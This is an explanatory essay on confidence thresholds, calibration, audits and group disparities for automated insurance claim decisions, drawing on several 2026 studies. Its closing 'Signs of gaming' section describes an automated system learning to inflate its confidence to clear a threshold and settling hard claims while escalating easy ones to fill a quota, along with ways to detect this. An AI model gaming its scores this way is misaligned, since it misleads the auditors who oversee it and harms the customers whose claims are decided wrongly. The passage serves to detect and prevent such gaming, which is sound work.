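The system is right on 88% of the handwritten claims it rates at 94%, so settling one still costs €8 more than sending it to a clerk. Clerks also now get printed claims rated between 92% and 94% that the system should have settled. Raising the threshold to 98% would protect the handwritten claims, but it would waste up to €12 on each additional printed one. The insurer should subtract 6 points from the system's confidence on handwritten claims and leave the threshold at 92%.

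Relying on the average can even lead to a change in the wrong direction. The model in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) was underconfident overall, typically stating 75% to 85% confidence where it was always right. But when signs of Alzheimer's-type decline conflicted with signs of depression, it was right 44% of the time at an average confidence of 73%. If this result, from only nine trials, holds up, a hospital that relaxed the threshold because the model was underconfident overall would let more of these errors through.

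Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, found a similar pattern in a classifier of toxic comments. Its confidence was off by 1.3 points on average, but by 4 to 14 points on comments that mentioned particular groups, such as Jewish or gay people. Some of that difference may be noise, since this measure tends to overstate the error in small samples and some groups had only about a hundred comments. The standard correction, which rescales all confidence scores by one factor, changed nothing because the average error was already small.

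Withholding the 30% of Surana's cases on which the classifier was least confident cut the overall error rate from 5.35% to 0.75%. But the error rate on comments that mentioned white people stayed 11 points above the rate on comments that mentioned no group. The classifier made many of those errors with high confidence, so a confidence threshold didn't withhold them.

An insurer may not know in advance which kinds of claim to compare. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) use one sample to group cases with similar values of the features that predict the outcome, then measure errors in a separate sample. They tried this on synthetic data based on an algorithm that selects patients for extra care. The predictions showed no detectable error overall, but they were too low for the sickest third of cases and too high for the rest.

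### When conditions change

A correction can go badly out of date, as the September 2026 study of the Columbia River model by Yu and colleagues shows. They trained the model on data from before 2011, calibrated it on data from 2011 to 2014 and tested it on later years, when it was wrong on about 7% of days. They then applied it unchanged to ten other river stations, where it was wrong on 34% to 83% of days. Chow's rule, applied to the model's confidence, sent only 8% to 36% of those days to review.

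The model's ranking of days by risk had also become nearly useless. When reviewers who were right 95% of the time checked the riskiest-looking half of all days, the average daily cost fell only from 1.87 to 1.77 units, where one unit is the cost of a review.

Recalibration helped at the original station. The researchers made a deliberately overconfident version of the model, which had a cost of 1.48 units a day under Chow's rule. A correction learned from past errors lowered that to 0.57, close to the sound model's 0.42. A simple correction that treated predictions of warm and safe days separately lowered the cost for six of 12 other models. A more elaborate correction that used several other signals did no better on average. The researchers didn't recalibrate at the new stations, so the study doesn't show how many local cases a correction would need.

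A check for unfamiliar data, like the one that flagged every day at those stations, uses only the inputs. If the insurer changes what a policy covers, the right decisions will change but the invoices will look the same as before, so only a new audit would reveal the errors.

Raising the threshold can also make accuracy worse. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) gives the exact condition under which this can't happen. In every confidence band, the system's accuracy must be no higher than its accuracy across all the cases above that band. An insurer can check this by sorting its audited claims into confidence bands.

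Doku tested the condition on film ratings, using the number of past ratings as the measure of confidence. For new users, dropping the least confident quarter of predictions cut the typical error from 1.057 to 1.012 stars. When the system predicted later ratings from earlier ones, dropping the least confident tenth helped slightly, but dropping a quarter raised the error from 1.027 to 1.035. Having plenty of past ratings doesn't mean that people's tastes have stayed the same. Disagreement among five models was a better guide, though imperfect. The effects are small, but an insurer could have the same problem if its system is most confident about common treatments and vets then change how they bill for them.

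Audits therefore have to be recent, and they take up clerks' time. In Deng's simulation with online payments, people reviewed 27% of all payments when 5% were audited, because there was too little evidence to automate more. With 10% audited, the total fell to 23%, and with 30% it rose to 38%. The results also depended heavily on how fast the bank assumed fraud could change. The bank allowed at most 2% of automatically approved payments to be fraudulent. If it assumed that this rate could rise by 0.05 percentage points a day, the automated share fell from 84% to 5%, because the audits were about two weeks old on average.

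Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, use the audit to correct the threshold continuously. People review every case below the threshold and a random few above it. Each error found above the threshold raises it, and each one found below lowers it slightly. If people check 5% of the cases above and the goal is that 10% of errors escape review, an error found above moves the threshold 170 times as far as one found below. The error found above has a larger effect because it stands for 20 errors, most of which nobody saw.

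Gibbs and colleagues prove that the share of errors that escape review approaches the goal as long as errors keep occurring and reviewers catch every error they see. This holds even if conditions change or the confidence scores are meaningless, although poor scores lead to more reviews. The method doesn't control the cost of the errors that escape, so the insurer would still have to compare the error rate near the threshold with 8%.

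### Differences between groups of people

A model's confidence can also be less reliable for some people than for others. In *Calibrated?*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) gave nine language models 2,364 medical exam questions, then added one sentence about the patient that was meant to be irrelevant to the answer. When the sentence described the patient as homosexual, accuracy fell in all nine models, by 0.3 to 7.2 percentage points. The effect was mostly smaller when the sentence described the patient as heterosexual.

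The Brier score, used to measure calibration, also got worse in every model, but it depends on accuracy too, so the lower accuracy may explain part of the change. The evidence of worse calibration is clearer for GPT-4.1-mini, whose accuracy fell by 3 points while its confidence fell by only 0.1. A threshold on confidence would therefore have caught few of the additional errors.

Such differences aren't inevitable. In *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine*, the predicted number of events matched the observed number among Black, White, female and male patients alike. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, which predicts deaths in intensive care, did find gaps of 2.4 points for Black patients and 3.0 points in the opposite direction for patients of other or unknown race. Gaps like these partly cancel in an overall average,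 so an insurer has to check each group separately.

Modenesi and colleagues point out that a gap between groups can have two causes. One group may have more of the cases that the model gets wrong for everyone, or the model may treat similar people differently. The synthetic care data showed both. Black patients were overrepresented in the third of cases where the model underestimated illness, and a gap between Black and White patients remained within that third. If an insurer finds only the first cause, correcting that kind of claim for everyone is enough. If it finds the second, it also has to find out why the model gives similar customers different estimates.

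### Signs of gaming

Some problems arise because the system, or the team that runs it, has learned to score well under the price. One sign is that escalations fall while audited errors rise. Raising the price should cause some of this, since the newly settled claims are riskier than the rest. Suppose the system used to settle 600 claims a day with 3% errors, and after the price rises it settles another 150 with 10% errors. The overall error rate should then be about 4.4%. If the audited rate is 7%, something else has changed. Rerunning a fixed set of old claims with known answers shows whether the system has changed or the new claims are harder.

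Claims may also cluster just above the 92% threshold. If the system used to rate 100 claims a day between 90% and 92% and another 100 between 92% and 94%, and now rates 20 and 180, it has probably learned to raise its ratings of doubtful claims to clear the threshold. The audit would be slow to show this. If the system is actually right on 91% of the 80 additional claims, average accuracy in the upper band falls only from 93% to 92%. The insurer should also track the number of claims in each band.

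When the system has to fill a quota, it may escalate easy claims and settle the hard ones. Clerks will then agree with the system's provisional decision on nearly every claim they see, while errors rise among the claims it settled. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns of deliberate abuse, in which an institution defers decisions about people it would rather not serve. An insurer could do this by sending expensive customers' claims to a slow queue. An auditor can detect this by comparing how often different customers' claims go to clerks when the real chance of a correct decision is the same.

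English practices raised their hospital activity during the period used to set their budgets, and a team that knows which claims the auditors will check can likewise handle those claims differently. Someone outside the team should choose the claims to audit, and only after the system has settled them.
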